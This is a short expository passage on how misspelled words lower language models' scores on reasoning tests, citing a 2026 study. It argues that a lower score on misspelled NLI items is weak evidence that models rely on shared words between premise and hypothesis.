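Spelling errors also make words unfamiliar. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, replaced one letter in 10% of the words in four reasoning tests, none of them NLI. GPT-5.4's average score fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with its reasoning mode on. Adding filler such as "um" had little effect on four smaller open models, so longer text alone doesn't explain the damage. Zhu and colleagues found that misspelled words break into unusual tokens, which then attract too much of the model's attention.

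Misspelling a word in an NLI hypothesis also reduces overlap, because the word no longer matches its counterpart in the premise. But spelling errors lower models' scores even on arithmetic problems, which have no premise and hypothesis to compare. A lower score on a misspelled NLI test is therefore not good evidence that a model relies on shared words.
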